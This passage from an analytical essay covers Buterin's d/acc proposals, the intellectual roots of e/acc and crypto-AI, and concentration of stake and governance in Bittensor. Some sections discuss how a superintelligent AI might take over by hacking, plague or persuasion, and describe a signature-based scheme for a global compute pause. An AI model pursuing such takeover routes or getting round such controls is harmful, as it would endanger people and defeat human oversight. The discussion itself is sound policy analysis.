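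Wiblin also suggested that a disagreement about authority lies behind the public argument over whether AI will go rogue. Roughly speaking, some people most fear anarchy, where nobody can stop a dangerous AI, and others most fear tyranny by the body that could stop it. Wiblin grew up in Australia under a government he could mostly trust. Buterin, who reminded Wiblin that he is from Russia, agreed and added that distrust of authority is not just an American libertarian habit. People who would accept their own government running the world might feel differently about one chosen at random.

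This helps explain why the essay did so well. Wiblin thought it might be the only thing that both Andreessen and an account called AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes had ever shared approvingly. But he also raised the cynical explanation that everyone liked it because Buterin had not taken a side on whether to slow AI down.

### If there are only five years

AI safety advocates made much the same complaint. They said better vaccines and safer software would be excellent if superintelligence were fifty years away, but it might be only five or six. Buterin found this the most compelling criticism of his essay. He responded in *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) by setting out the rules he would support if AI were both very dangerous and close.

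He was wary of most regulation. Lawmakers had proposed to identify dangerous models by their training cost, but the Chinese company DeepSeek had just trained a leading model for about $6 million. He also thought that armed forces were the most likely source of a catastrophe, and governments usually exempt them from safety rules.

Legal liability was his first choice because it doesn't depend on predicting what the technology will look like. He would put much of it on users, who decide what an AI does. They would then prefer tools that follow instructions closely over agents that act on their own. Because some users are anonymous or have no money, he would also hold companies liable if they develop an AI or offer it as a service. He proposed extending liability to the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over to commit a catastrophic act. A laboratory would then have a strong reason to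 secure its DNA synthesizer, regardless of who built the AI.

Lawsuits work best when courts still function after the harm and the defendant can pay. Buterin admitted that they do nothing about armies. Making hacking victims liable could also bankrupt a small clinic with old computers, and he warned against spreading liability so widely that small innovators fear being sued.

If liability did not seem strong enough, he would want the world to be able to reduce its available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. He described one way to do it:

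1. Manufacturers put a secure chip into industrial AI hardware but not into consumer devices.
2. The hardware keeps running only if it receives three signatures every week, one from each of three major international bodies. At least one of these must have no military ties.
3. The same signatures work for every machine, so the signers can't keep one country's data centers running and stop another's.
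4. If any signature is missing, all the hardware stops.

He thought a year of work in an emergency could be worth a hundred years of complacency. A reduction of this size would also leave an AI with a tenth to a hundredth of the computing power, which might determine whether people could stop it.

The proposal is surprising from someone who distrusts central control. Less than a year earlier, he had told 80,000 Hours that the machinery for a global pause would be a "lever" that many factions would try to seize. He designed the scheme to make that lever less useful. Someone who captured one of the three bodies could stop everyone's AI but could not use that power to get an AI of their own, and nobody could exempt a friendly army. Laptops would keep working, so nobody would need to spy on private homes. He also thought that having to go online every week for a signature would be annoying enough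 to discourage anyone from extending the system to consumers.

Buterin contrasted his idea with a plan by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wanted the United States to win the AI race and then make China accept limits. He thought this would combine the dangers of a race with those of a monopoly. If limits were necessary, he preferred that they be the same for everyone.

Each of the three bodies could only stop things, but it would still have a veto over an industry on which much of the economy may depend, and it could demand a great deal in return for its signature. The scheme also depends on the chips being in place, and data centers are full of hardware without them. A country that secretly made its own unlocked processors would gain a huge advantage from a pause, though Buterin expected random inspections to help. If superintelligence were five years away, manufacturers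 and governments would have to start work almost immediately.

He regarded both measures as stopgaps. He reasoned that in about five years, a laptop will probably be able to do anything a supercomputer can do now, so a pause is useful only if people spend it strengthening their defenses.

### Work done under the name

In November 2024, Ethereum developers held a day of talks on d/acc at Devcon 7, their main conference. According to Devcon's *d/acc Discovery Day*, Buterin was one of four organizers, and the subjects ranged from pandemic prevention to brain technology and decentralized AI. Buterin and the economists Robin Hanson and Eli Dourado (2024) then discussed d/acc for half an hour in *d/acc closing panel*. Buterin was pleased that specialists from such different fields had taken a real interest in each other's work.

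Entrepreneur First, a startup investor, opened a program for companies working on defensive technology in 2024. The firm paid founders' living expenses for 12 weeks while they looked for partners and ideas, and it got an option to invest $250,000 in each company. Its co-founder Matt Clifford had helped lead the first international AI Safety Summit, held in Britain in 2023.

The largest sum of money came from Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency named after a breed of dog, which people sent to Buterin in huge quantities in 2021. He gave a large part of it to an Indian Covid relief fund, expecting it to fetch at most $25 million, but the fund sold it for about $470 million. Part of this went to Balvi, which pays for air filtering, vaccines, cheap tests and research on long Covid. Balvi began before Buterin invented the term d/acc, so it is better evidence of where his ideas came from than of their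 results.

A popular label can also attract people who change only how they describe themselves. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that when he recommends something to Ethereum developers, perhaps 10% of the response is new behavior and 90% is people explaining that they were already doing it. By 2025, some people who called themselves d/acc openly said they focused on offense. Buterin also acknowledged that companies with closed designs still led most of the fields he cared about, including vaccines and brain-computer interfaces.

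### Which technologies are defensive?

Nielsen admired the essay but thought that sorting technologies into defensive and offensive would be surprisingly difficult. Many countries with nuclear weapons say they have them for defense. A vaccine saves lives, but a government that withholds it from its enemies can use it to kill.

Buterin had already conceded that some technologies serve both offense and defense. He compared defense to freedom, which people value even though they find it hard to define. That is reasonable for a philosophy, but investors and regulators have to decide about particular projects. One practical test is what would happen if everyone had the technology, including the people most likely to abuse it. Missiles fail this test, while air filters pass easily because an attacker's filter harms no one.

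Even by this test, AI itself has mixed results. Buterin argued that AI programs that find bugs in software will eventually favor defense, because developers can run them before release and leave attackers nothing to exploit. In the meantime, hospitals and power companies depend on old software that nobody has checked this way, and attackers can search it with the same programs. Human bodies are even harder to repair. Wiblin noted that a programmer can fix a flaw in a computer almost at once, but nobody can rewrite everyone's immune system when an AI discovers a weakness in it.

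### Who would pay for it?

Clean air and secure software are public goods. They protect people who never paid for them, so a company that provides them can charge for only a small part of their value. Nielsen noted that the makers of the Covid vaccines had captured almost none of the benefit, and thought the world would have been better off in the long run if their profits had been ten times as large. Buterin had asked developers to build more defensive technology without explaining how the market would reward them for it.

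At Devcon, Dourado (2024) argued in *The political economy of d/acc* that private groups have often paid for public goods throughout economic history, and that the same methods could apply to AI risk. In 2025, Buterin proposed "deep funding", in which jurors answer simple questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third. Anyone can enter an AI model to answer thousands of similar questions, and the system combines the models that agree best with the jurors. This could help divide money fairly, but someone still has to provide it. Liability may help more, since it would make companies pay for their own protection.

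Nielsen also doubted that open source would spread power, as d/acc relies on it to do. He thought control would go to the people who make the tools, however open the tools were. He wrote that anyone may change the code of the web browser he uses, but that in practice he, like nearly everyone, has to use what its makers provide. He acknowledged that AI that writes software on request could weaken this objection, but he expected it to help only a little, because even specifying what one wants takes skill.

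### Defense against something smarter

The most serious objections are about attacks that no defense can stop. Nielsen worried about "recipes for ruin", technologies that, like Bostrom's imaginary homemade bomb, are easy to make and could destroy civilization. If such recipes exist, Nielsen saw no safe policy except not discovering them, and d/acc offers no way to prevent their discovery. The computer scientist Wei Dai made a related argument, which Wiblin put to Buterin, that an AI that accelerates every branch of science will accelerate the dangerous ones too. A single branch that favors attackers might be enough to ruin everything.

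Buterin replied that strength in one field can make up for weakness in another. Cannons made castles obsolete, but it isn't clear that attackers have a greater advantage in war now than a thousand years ago. He also said that the transition could be much more dangerous than the final state. Like bayeslord's case for spreading capabilities step by step, his reply works only for threats that leave time to adapt.

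Liron Shapira, who debated Goertzel, has challenged d/acc on similar grounds. He argues that defenses will fail against a superintelligence because a defender has to protect every weak point, while a much smarter attacker needs to find only one that nobody had noticed. Engineers can test their defenses against human hackers and known viruses, but not against a mind that thinks of things they can't.

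Buterin asked how an AI would take over. It might hack computers, release a plague, or persuade people to trust it and distrust one another, and he had a category of defense for each. Every route that people close makes the AI's task harder. But he admitted to Wiblin that advanced nanotechnology could get past his biological defenses. In the 2023 essay, he had written that no group of people using tools with their hands could hold its own against an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than they do.

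He and Shapira are therefore closer on the main point than they first appear. Neither expects air filters and secure software to hold off a hostile superintelligence indefinitely. Such defenses could still stop an AI that is only somewhat more capable than people, or a person using one as a weapon, and a failed attack might give enough warning to justify a pause. That would be valuable if AI improves gradually. If it goes from manageable to overwhelming in a few weeks, the defenders may get no warning, and d/acc then depends on its signers stopping the hardware in time.

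## Whether the idea spread or arose several times

Goertzel, Verdon and Buterin disagree about how dangerous AI is, but all three warn against letting one company, government or committee control it. Goertzel applied this warning to AGI about a decade before the other two did. Several writers have concluded that the newer movements descend from the transhumanism of the 1990s, but the dates alone do not show this, because two groups can reach the same conclusion independently, especially if both already distrust governments.

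### What would count as evidence

Four kinds of evidence could help show whether an idea passed from one group to another. The same person may have belonged to both groups, or the later group may cite the earlier one. Members of both may have used the same mailing list or magazine, though this shows only that the idea could have passed between them. Both groups may also use the same unusual words. For a similar reason, scholars trying to identify which manuscript a medieval scribe copied look for shared mistakes, because two careful scribes could each get a passage right on their own but would rarely make the same odd mistake.

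How much a resemblance proves depends on a ratio:

P(resemblance | inheritance) / P(resemblance | independent origin)

Suppose that 95% of people who learned their politics from the Extropians distrust central planning, and that 90% of libertarian programmers who never heard of the Extropians distrust it too. The ratio of these two rates is about 1.06, so libertarian programmers' distrust of central planning is almost no evidence of whether they got it from the Extropians.

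Transhumanism could also have spread without the argument that no single body should control AGI. That argument is only a small part of transhumanism, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky never adopted it, although they too took part in the Extropians' discussions.

### Goertzel and the early cryptographers

Goertzel himself connected crypto-AI to transhumanism. A profile by the AI podcast TWIML lists him as head of the SingularityNET Foundation and chair of Humanity+, a nonprofit that Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded in 1998 as the World Transhumanist Association. Goertzel had argued for open AGI in print five years before he started SingularityNET, and he gave transhumanism as his motive for the project.

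Transhumanists had also helped develop the ideas behind cryptocurrency. Max More founded and edited the magazine Extropy, which ran to 17 issues between 1988 and 1996. Reboil's *Extropy* credits Nick Szabo with four articles and Hal Finney with two. Szabo invented the smart contract and published an early account of it in the magazine. Finney received the first bitcoin payment, in 2009. When he died in 2014, the cryonics organization that More then ran preserved his body in the hope that someone would revive him.

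The writer Giulio Prisco, in *A conversation with Max More*, recalls that members of the Extropian mailing list were exploring cryptocurrency and smart contracts long before either became mainstream. Szabo's and Finney's articles support his account, which matters because old members might well exaggerate their movement's foresight.

Other crypto-AI founders had their own reasons. McConaghy started from large companies' advantage in data. Polosukhin and Skidanov began NEAR as an AI company and turned to blockchains partly because they had trouble paying programmers in other countries for training examples. Neither route depended on transhumanist influence, although Ocean and Fetch.ai adopted some of Goertzel's vocabulary in 2024, when they joined him in an alliance named after artificial superintelligence.

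### Extropians welcome e/acc

Prisco is also the source most supportive of a link between the Extropians and e/acc. He trained as a physicist and was once executive director of the World Transhumanist Association. In December 2023, days after Forbes identified Beff Jezos, he considered whether to call himself an effective accelerationist in Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023). He had been a "card-carrying extropian" since the 1990s, and e/acc gave him "similar vibes". He had looked for reasons not to adopt the label and so far had found none. Although the movement was mostly about AI, he thought it was really about everything the Extropians used to discuss, including nanotechnology, mind uploading and crypto.

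Prisco (2024), in *Q/A on Artificial Intelligence (AI) and effective accelerationism (e/acc)*, called e/acc "a version of extropianism adapted to this decade". Yet he traces its name to a pun on effective altruism and part of its philosophy to Nick Land. He bases the Extropian connection on similarities between the two movements, above all their optimism and libertarian politics. On similar grounds, he calls the Italian futurists, who celebrated speed and machines before the First World War, a direct precursor of both, but resemblances this loose can connect almost any two movements that like technology.

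Prisco says little about decentralizing AGI. He opposes halting AI research because that would leave the technology to China and terrorist groups. He also thinks that people will be unable to control a superintelligence, which gives him less reason to care who owns the first one. He wants an e/acc "with a human face" because he finds Land's picture of capitalism indifferent to suffering.

In November 2024, More announced a new essay on e/acc in his newsletter. His summary, reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, refers to the movement's "unacknowledged roots in extropian transhumanism" and in several writers on the singularity. So the Extropians' leading figure thinks e/acc drew on their ideas, but accepts that its founders did not say so. He judged the movement more right than wrong and outlined a variant, long/acc, which would speed up life extension.

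### What the founders of e/acc cite

Verdon gave a different account of the movement's origins. In his launch tweet, quoted in The New Atlantis, he called e/acc a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere", meaning the wilder fringe of Twitter's technology accounts. In the principles of July 2022, beff credited Jeremy England, Land and the cryptocurrency investor Balaji Srinivasan, who proposed the "network state", an online community that acquires territory and governs itself. Verdon imagined an archipelago of these states competing for members and money. The idea resembles More's "polycentric" system of 1996, but Verdon did not mention More.

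Verdon's vocabulary also shows Land's influence, since it includes two terms that a physicist would be unlikely to arrive at alone. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Verdon called pessimism "hyperstitious", meaning that belief in a bad future makes it more likely, and he hoped for "deterritorialization in the space of ideas". Land's circle at Warwick University coined "hyperstition" in the 1990s. "Deterritorialization" comes from the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, on whom Land drew heavily.

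The newsletter Ecstatic Integration describes Land's philosophy as a nihilist version of Californian Extropianism, which would make e/acc an indirect descendant of the Extropians, through Land. Establishing that would require evidence that Land took his ideas from them. Two groups writing about markets and machines in the same decade could have developed similar ideas independently.

The name of Verdon's company, Extropic, is the most obvious resemblance to the Extropians, but he designs computers around the physics of entropy and could easily have come up with it himself. Tom Bell coined "extropy" in the late 1980s. Writing as T0Morrow (1996), in *Original inspiration for 'extropy'?*, he called the word "a pretty obvious derivation" from entropy. He had since learned that a 1983 science fiction novel used "extropic" for a scale of colors, and he believed that someone else had used the word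 in information theory.

Verdon has also said that e/acc adds "pinches of cosmism" to accelerationism. This is the closest he comes to citing Goertzel's circle, because Goertzel published *A Cosmist Manifesto* in 2010 and took its ten basic convictions mostly from Prisco. But Verdon may have meant the older Russian cosmism, whose followers included the rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky.

Other remarks suggest that Verdon did not know the transhumanists well. He wrote in the principles that e/acc has no particular allegiance to biology, "in contrast to transhumanism", although many transhumanists want to leave biology behind. More's summary also mentions errors in this contrast. Verdon told Fridman that he was "for death", because societies need newcomers to keep adapting, though he wanted people to live longer than they do now. Defeating death was a central aim of the Extropians. Verdon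 also disliked the term AGI, which Goertzel did much to popularize, because it treats human intelligence as the standard.

In his manifesto, Andreessen credits the transhumanist Ray Kurzweil with the law of accelerating returns, the idea that technological advances speed up later ones. The law concerns the pace of progress, not who should control AI.

### Other routes to the same distrust

From 1992, programmers who called themselves cypherpunks used a mailing list to discuss how to protect privacy with encryption instead of relying on laws or companies. Szabo summed up their distrust of middlemen in the title of a 2001 essay, *Trusted Third Parties Are Security Holes*. A bank that approves payments can refuse them, and a company that stores messages can read them, so the cypherpunks wanted software that would make the middleman unnecessary. Most of the crypto-AI case is the same argument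 with an AI lab in place of the bank, and it requires no theory of superintelligence. This source of the idea overlaps with transhumanism, since Szabo and Finney belonged to both groups.

Programmers could also have got the idea from free software. In 1983 Richard Stallman began a campaign for programs that anyone may run, study, change and share, because he thought other programs gave the developer power over the user. Eric Raymond later popularized the practical argument that bugs are easier to find when many people can read the code, which Hibbard, Goertzel and Pitt applied to AGI. The transhumanists had themselves borrowed from free software, and a developer who wants open weights today could have taken the idea directly from Stallman or Raymond.

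Free-market economics was just as widely available. The Observer (1995) reported that the Extropians drew on Hayek, the novelist Ayn Rand and theories of complexity and chaos. Verdon's case against planners resembles Hayek's, but he made it in the language of control engineering. He complained that regulators predict the effects of a sudden change with "low-order" models. A second-order model looks like this:

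f(x + h) ≈ f(x) + f′(x)·h + ½·f″(x)·h²

Here f is an outcome such as economic output, x is the present strictness of a rule and h is the change. The approximation is good for small changes and usually gets worse for large ones. In a chaotic system, errors also grow exponentially with time:

error(t) ≈ error(0)·e^(λt), with λ > 0

A planner would therefore soon predict badly even with a camera in every room, so Verdon's objection goes further than Hayek's.

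Verdon also drew a lesson from his old job in quantum computing. Quantum computers are so sensitive to stray disturbances that engineers spread each piece of information over many parts, and damage to one part then does not destroy it. The simplest version, for an ordinary computer, keeps three copies of a bit and takes a majority vote. If each copy goes wrong independently with probability p, the vote goes wrong with probability

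3p² − 2p³

When p is 1%, this comes to about 0.03%. Verdon told Fridman that people, like quantum bits, can fail or become corrupt, so no small group should control much. He cited OpenAI, where a few board members had almost brought down the company. The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, but someone rich enough could bribe two of the three. Still, the idea is a natural one for a quantum engineer, and Verdon would not have needed the Extropians to reach it.

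Hostility to effective altruism gave e/acc much of its tone. Among transhumanist authors, the founders engaged most clearly with Bostrom, whose paper on vulnerable worlds they read as an opponent's plan.

In Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, the writer Molly White explains the movement more bluntly, arguing that effective altruism and e/acc both put a philosophical gloss on Silicon Valley's greed and self-regard. This may explain why investors took up e/acc just as legislators were considering rules for AI and cryptocurrency, but it is less useful for explaining where the founders found their arguments.

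### Buterin's sources

Buterin has openly acknowledged that the cypherpunks influenced him. He cited work by Szabo, Finney and Wei Dai, a cryptographer who had proposed a digital currency called b-money in 1998, in Ethereum's original white paper. Ethereum's developers named three small units of its currency after the same men. A month after proposing d/acc, Buterin published the essay *Make Ethereum Cypherpunk Again*. Szabo and Finney had also written for Extropy, so Buterin learned at least secondhand from people in the Extropian movement.

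Buterin shares the transhumanists' interest in longer lives, and in 2018 he gave about $2.4 million to the SENS Research Foundation, which studies how to repair the damage of aging. That interest does not bear on who should control AI. His ideas about safety are more closely connected to transhumanism. He said he was rebranding differential technological development, an effective altruist idea that Bostrom proposed in 2002 in a journal of the World Transhumanist Association. Bostrom wanted defenses to arrive before the dangers they protect against.

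The part of d/acc about which technologies should come first has a transhumanist source. Buterin draws the part about spreading power mainly from the cypherpunks and his own experience with Ethereum.

Buterin took the "acc" in d/acc from e/acc. Verdon and Prisco both call d/acc a "fork", a programmer's term for a modified copy of an existing project, and Verdon told Fridman that it was an attempt to find a middle ground between e/acc and AI safety. The term overstates e/acc's influence, because Buterin was writing about decentralization years before e/acc existed.

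### The TESCREAL thesis

Timnit Gebru, who ridiculed e/acc at its launch, and the philosopher Émile Torres place these movements in a much larger group of ideologies. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect AI to set off a sudden leap in technology, and cosmists hope that people will merge with machines and remake the universe. Yudkowsky founded the rationalist community, which tries to improve how people reason. Longtermists think that effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics. Torres was a longtermist before deciding that the philosophy was dangerous. Gebru and Torres argue that these ideologies started the race to build AGI, and in a 2024 paper they traced the ideologies back to 20th-century eugenics.

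Torres applied the thesis to e/acc in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, soon after OpenAI dismissed and reinstated Altman. Torres wrote that on a five-foot map of ideologies, e/acc and effective altruism would be about an inch apart, and the study of AI's present harms would be about three feet away. Effective accelerationists and longtermists both want an enormous civilization spread across space, and both would accept machines as humanity's heirs if the machines were conscious. Torres called their quarrel a "family dispute" because they differ mainly over whether AGI is likely to kill everyone.

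One very good example from Torres is the Singularity Institute, which began in 2000 with the mission of accelerating progress toward AI. Yudkowsky, who developed his warnings there, came to fear the technology he had wanted to speed up, but he kept much the same hopes for the distant future.

Torres's evidence for e/acc's ancestry is thinner. It includes the name Extropic and Prisco's remark that Extropianism, futurism and cosmism share a spirit with e/acc. Because Torres relies on Prisco here, the two are not independent sources, although Prisco is friendly to e/acc and Torres is hostile. Torres also connects Andreessen's charge that delaying AI amounts to murder with the Extropians' "proactionary principle", which requires people to count the harm of not building a technology. The economist Sam Peltzman had already counted the cost of delayed medicines in 1973, so Andreessen could have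 taken that reasoning from economics instead.

Ozy Brennan accepts part of the thesis in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk. A medieval peasant listening to Republicans and Democrats argue would notice that both believe in elections, free criticism of rulers and equal laws, and "liberal democracy" is a good name for what they share. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Andreessen can argue about AI only because both assume that human minds are not unique and that AI will help determine the future. Brennan thinks the acronym can help outsiders notice these assumptions, but that Torres confuses the premises of a conversation with the beliefs of everyone in it. An effective altruist, for example, may worry about advanced AI and still reject transhumanism.

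The criticism applies especially to control over AGI. Goertzel wants many people to build it, Yudkowsky wants an international ban, and Verdon wants to separate AI from the state. Since all three belong to the same family, membership cannot explain why some of them favor decentralization, though it may help explain why they all expect AI to become powerful enough for its control to matter. That expectation also reached the frontier labs. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had worked for Goertzel and suggested the term AGI to him.

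### How strong each link is

| Possible link | Main evidence | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanist AGI research to SingularityNET | Goertzel has led organizations in both | Documented |
| Transhumanist AGI research to other crypto-AI projects | A shared alliance from 2024, but separate starting points | Plausible |
| Extropians to cryptocurrency | Szabo and Finney wrote for Extropy | Documented |
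| Extropian outlook to e/acc | Prisco and More see a likeness; Verdon mentions cosmism | Plausible |
| Transhumanist case for decentralized AGI to e/acc | No known citation or distinctive wording | Unsupported |
| Land to e/acc | Verdon credits him and uses his circle's vocabulary | Documented |
| Cypherpunks to d/acc | Buterin cites them | Documented |
| Bostrom's differential development to d/acc | Buterin calls d/acc a rebranding of the idea | Documented |
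| Transhumanist case for decentralized AGI to d/acc | No known citation | Unsupported |

A link could be real even if no evidence supports it. Verdon or bayeslord may have read Goertzel years earlier and forgotten it, and people on Twitter seldom record where they first came across an idea.

Even if the groups had reached their conclusion independently, their agreement would be weak evidence for it, because their methods were not very different. Most of these people were programmers or technology investors who had seen open networks succeed, and they relied on similar economics and the same examples from open-source software. If Hayek's argument about human planners does not apply to a superintelligence, More and Andreessen both lose much of their case, whether or not either learned it from the other.

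## Whether token networks spread control in practice

Crypto-AI founders distrust central control, and some of their networks have now run long enough for outsiders to check whether they avoid it. Bittensor is a better test than the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance, where the quarrel was mostly over a treasury. Bittensor's blockchain records who controls the AI work itself, and its participants have trained a large language model together. It was also the largest decentralized-AI project by market value, at about $2.1 billion, when *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) compared it with Bitcoin.

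### How Bittensor decides who gets paid

Bittensor issues a token called TAO, with a limit of 21 million copied from Bitcoin, and gives new tokens to people who contribute to AI. The network consists of subnets, each a separate market for one kind of work, such as translating text or storing files. A subnet's owner designs the task, miners do the work, and validators test it and score each miner. Other holders can delegate their TAO to a validator they trust in return for a share of its earnings. For years owners received 18% of a subnet's new tokens, while miners and validators got 41% each. According to Bittensor's *Releases*, an upgrade in October 2026 let owners choose a different split within limits.

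Two honest validators may disagree about whether a translation is good. *HadAgent* (Jimenez, Weatherspoon and colleagues, 2026) calls Bittensor's method "fundamentally subjective" and proposes having other computers rerun the same model on the same input. That would catch a miner who faked the work, but somebody would still have to judge whether the answer was good.

Bittensor combines the judgments with a rule called Yuma Consensus. Each validator divides its score among the miners, and for each miner the network finds the highest score that validators with at least half the stake support. As Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* defines it, the consensus score for miner j is

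the largest w for which Σ Sᵢ · [Wᵢⱼ ≥ w] ≥ κ

Sᵢ is validator i's share of the stake, Wᵢⱼ is the score it gives miner j, and the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The threshold κ is normally 0.5, and Bittensor's *kappa* explains that subnet owners can't change it. The network lowers any score above the consensus to the consensus value and leaves lower scores unchanged.

Suppose that three validators hold 60%, 25% and 15% of the stake and disagree about miner X, who has one competitor, Y:

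| Validator | Stake | Score for X | Score for Y | X after the cut | Y after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| B | 25% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C | 15% | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

A's score is always the consensus, because B and C together have only 40% and can't support anything higher. The network then weights the remaining scores by stake:

X: 0.60 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.185

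Y: 0.60 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.65

X receives 0.185 / 0.835, or about 22% of the miners' reward, which is close to the 20% A thought it deserved. A stake-weighted average without the cut would have given X 33.5%, and an equal vote about 37%. If A had scored X at zero, X would have earned nothing, however highly B and C scored it. B and C together could not have done the same, because X would still have earned about 13% if both had scored it at zero.

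Without the rule, B could secretly run miner X and award itself a large income. Validators who score a miner above the consensus also lose some of their own earnings. In Bittensor's simulations, honest validators with 60% of the stake could keep their share if their miners produced 60% of the real value and scores didn't vary. They needed 73% when scores typically varied by 40% of the average. But these results assume that whoever holds most of the stake is honest. If A is cheating, the rule enforces A's scores and penalizes B for scoring accurately.

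It also tempts small validators to copy the scores of large ones instead of testing miners themselves. An optional "Null Consensus", which Bittensor lists as upcoming, would go further and base miners' rewards on the validator with the highest stake. On a subnet that adopted it, one validator could apparently decide what miners earn without holding a majority of the stake.

### How concentrated the stake was

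Lui and Sun collected 6.7 million daily records of stake and rewards for 121,567 wallets across all 64 Bittensor subnets active between March 2023 and February 2025. Both work for FLock.io, another decentralized-AI company, so they have an interest in finding fault with Bittensor, but their data are public and anyone can repeat the analysis.

In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake. They held less than half in only three subnets. Rewards were more evenly spread, and the top 1% received a median of 24% of them. In over half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets together held 51% of the stake, enough to dictate the consensus as A does in the example.

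These percentages make the stake look somewhat more concentrated than it was, because most wallets belong to miners, who don't need much stake. Lui and Sun also calculated the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which regulators use to measure the concentration of markets:

HHI = Σ sᵢ²

where sᵢ is each wallet's share. The index is 1 if a single wallet holds everything and 1/n if n wallets hold equal amounts. The median subnet scored 0.089, about the same as a subnet with 11 equal holders. Lui and Sun cite an American antitrust standard that would class this as unconcentrated. Eleven competitors may be plenty in the market for cement, but they are not many for a network that is supposed to belong to everyone, and six of them could agree on the scores in private. One person may also own several wallets.

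In most Bittensor subnets, the correlation between validators' stake and their reward was between 0.80 and 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect match. For miners it was 0.50 to 0.80, while the correlation between their performance and their reward was only 0.10 to 0.30. Lui and Sun conclude that rewards on Bittensor depend more on wealth than on quality.

The study shows convincingly that a few wallets could control the scoring, but not that good miners went unrewarded. Validators earn in proportion to stake by design. A miner's own stake isn't in the reward formula, and Bittensor adds rewards to stake, so successful miners may have large stakes because they earned a lot. Trust, the study's measure of a miner's performance, is the fraction of the miner's score that survives the cut. It is a poor guide to quality, because a useless miner whom every validator scored at 0.01 would have perfect trust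 and almost no income.

Lui and Sun's main proposal is to cap stake at the 88th percentile of wallets, so that anything a wallet held above that amount would not count. In their data, this raised the share of wallets needed for a 51% attack from 1–2% to about 20%. Gentler formulas, such as counting the logarithm of each stake, made an attack only two or three times harder. But a large holder could avoid the cap by splitting their stake among many wallets, so it would work only if Bittensor made extra wallets expensive or could tell who owned them. The second option would require someone to check identities.

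The data stop on February 12, 2025, the day before Bittensor changed how it divides new tokens among subnets. Until then, the 64 largest validators had decided the split. Under the new system, called dynamic TAO, each subnet has its own token, and a subnet's income depends on what traders will pay for that token. The validators no longer decide the split, but traders with more money still have more influence. Most holders also took little part. In 2026, FalconX's *State of Bittensor* counted 128 subnets but found only about 20% of the circulating TAO staked to them. Its author owns a business that tracks subnets and disclosed that he would benefit from interest in Bittensor.

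### Who can change the rules

Stake gives holders power within Bittensor's rules, but a much smaller group controls those rules. This became clear in July 2024, after a thief uploaded a fake version of Bittensor's software to PyPI, the site from which most programmers download Python packages. The fake copied users' private keys when they moved or staked tokens, and the thief used the keys to empty their wallets. According to *SoK*, a survey of blockchain-based AI (Lui, Sun and colleagues, 2024), the Bittensor team responded by putting the computers that confirm the chain's transactions behind a firewall and switching the network to a safe mode, which stopped all transactions.

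The team was probably right to stop the thefts, as a bank would have done. But it could also freeze everyone's money for other reasons, and token holders had no way to overrule it. The blockchain worked properly throughout. The weak point was an ordinary download site, which shows how much a decentralized network can depend on outside services.

A group of three people called the Triumvirate can still change any of Bittensor's rules if two of them agree. Bittensor describes them as trusted developers appointed early on by the Opentensor Foundation, the body behind the project. The developers have removed a senate that was elected by stake, and Bittensor's *Governance* confirms that holders now have no on-chain vote. Even a holder with 60% of all TAO could not formally block a change to the software.

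In April 2026 the arrangement led to a public break with Covenant AI, which ran three of Bittensor's best-known subnets. Its founder, Sam Dare, announced that the company was leaving and called Bittensor's governance "decentralization theatre". According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), Dare accused Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves of controlling the Triumvirate and punishing Covenant by cutting off its subnets' income. TAO fell from $338 to $285 within two hours.

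Steeves replied the next day that he couldn't suspend anyone's income and had no more privileges than any other holder. In The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026), he said he had sold some of Covenant's subnet tokens because the subnets weren't running, and that the sales came to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He admitted he had temporarily stopped Dare from deleting posts in a chat channel. He didn't answer the charge that he controlled the Triumvirate.

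Even if Steeves's account is entirely accurate, it shows another way a big investor can put pressure on a subnet's team without using an administrator's key. Under dynamic TAO, selling a subnet's token lowers the token's price and therefore the subnet's income. The sales themselves may have had little effect in this case, but a founder's sales can also alarm other holders, and Steeves acknowledged that people were bound to notice his.

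Bittensor's answer was to make the ownership of subnets contestable. Holders can now lock a subnet's tokens to build up "conviction", and the one with the most can take the subnet from its owner. Bittensor's *v431 upgrade* opened subnets to this in July 2026 once they were a year old and total conviction had passed 10% of the subnet's tokens. A month later, the developers raised the threshold to 18% and required a single holder to reach it alone. Conviction builds up roughly like this:

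conviction = L · (1 − e^(−t/43))

where L is the share of tokens locked and t is the time in days. Someone who locked 20% would need about 99 days to reach 18%, which gives the owner time to respond. An owner who neglects a subnet can now lose it, and that is a real limit on founders' power. The new owner, however, is simply whoever locked up the most money, and the miners who do the work have no say unless they have bought enough tokens.

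The plan for replacing the Triumvirate's direct control is more cautious. Bittensor's *Governance Plan*, updated in August 2026, sets out the steps:

1. A member of an appointed group of up to 20 proposers submits a change.
2. The Triumvirate has seven days to vote, and two of its three members must approve.
3. Up to 32 reviewers then have one or two days to object. Half of the seats go to the owners of the subnets with the highest token prices, and half to large stakers.
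4. The change takes effect unless at least 51% of the reviewers vote against it.

With all 32 seats filled by different people, 17 would have to object within about two days. The Triumvirate could no longer act alone, but nothing could pass without it. In May, TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor's Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet* reported that on-chain governance would arrive that summer. It had not reached the live network when Bittensor updated the plan in August, and the project's list of releases through October doesn't include it.

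### Whether scattered computers can train a leading model

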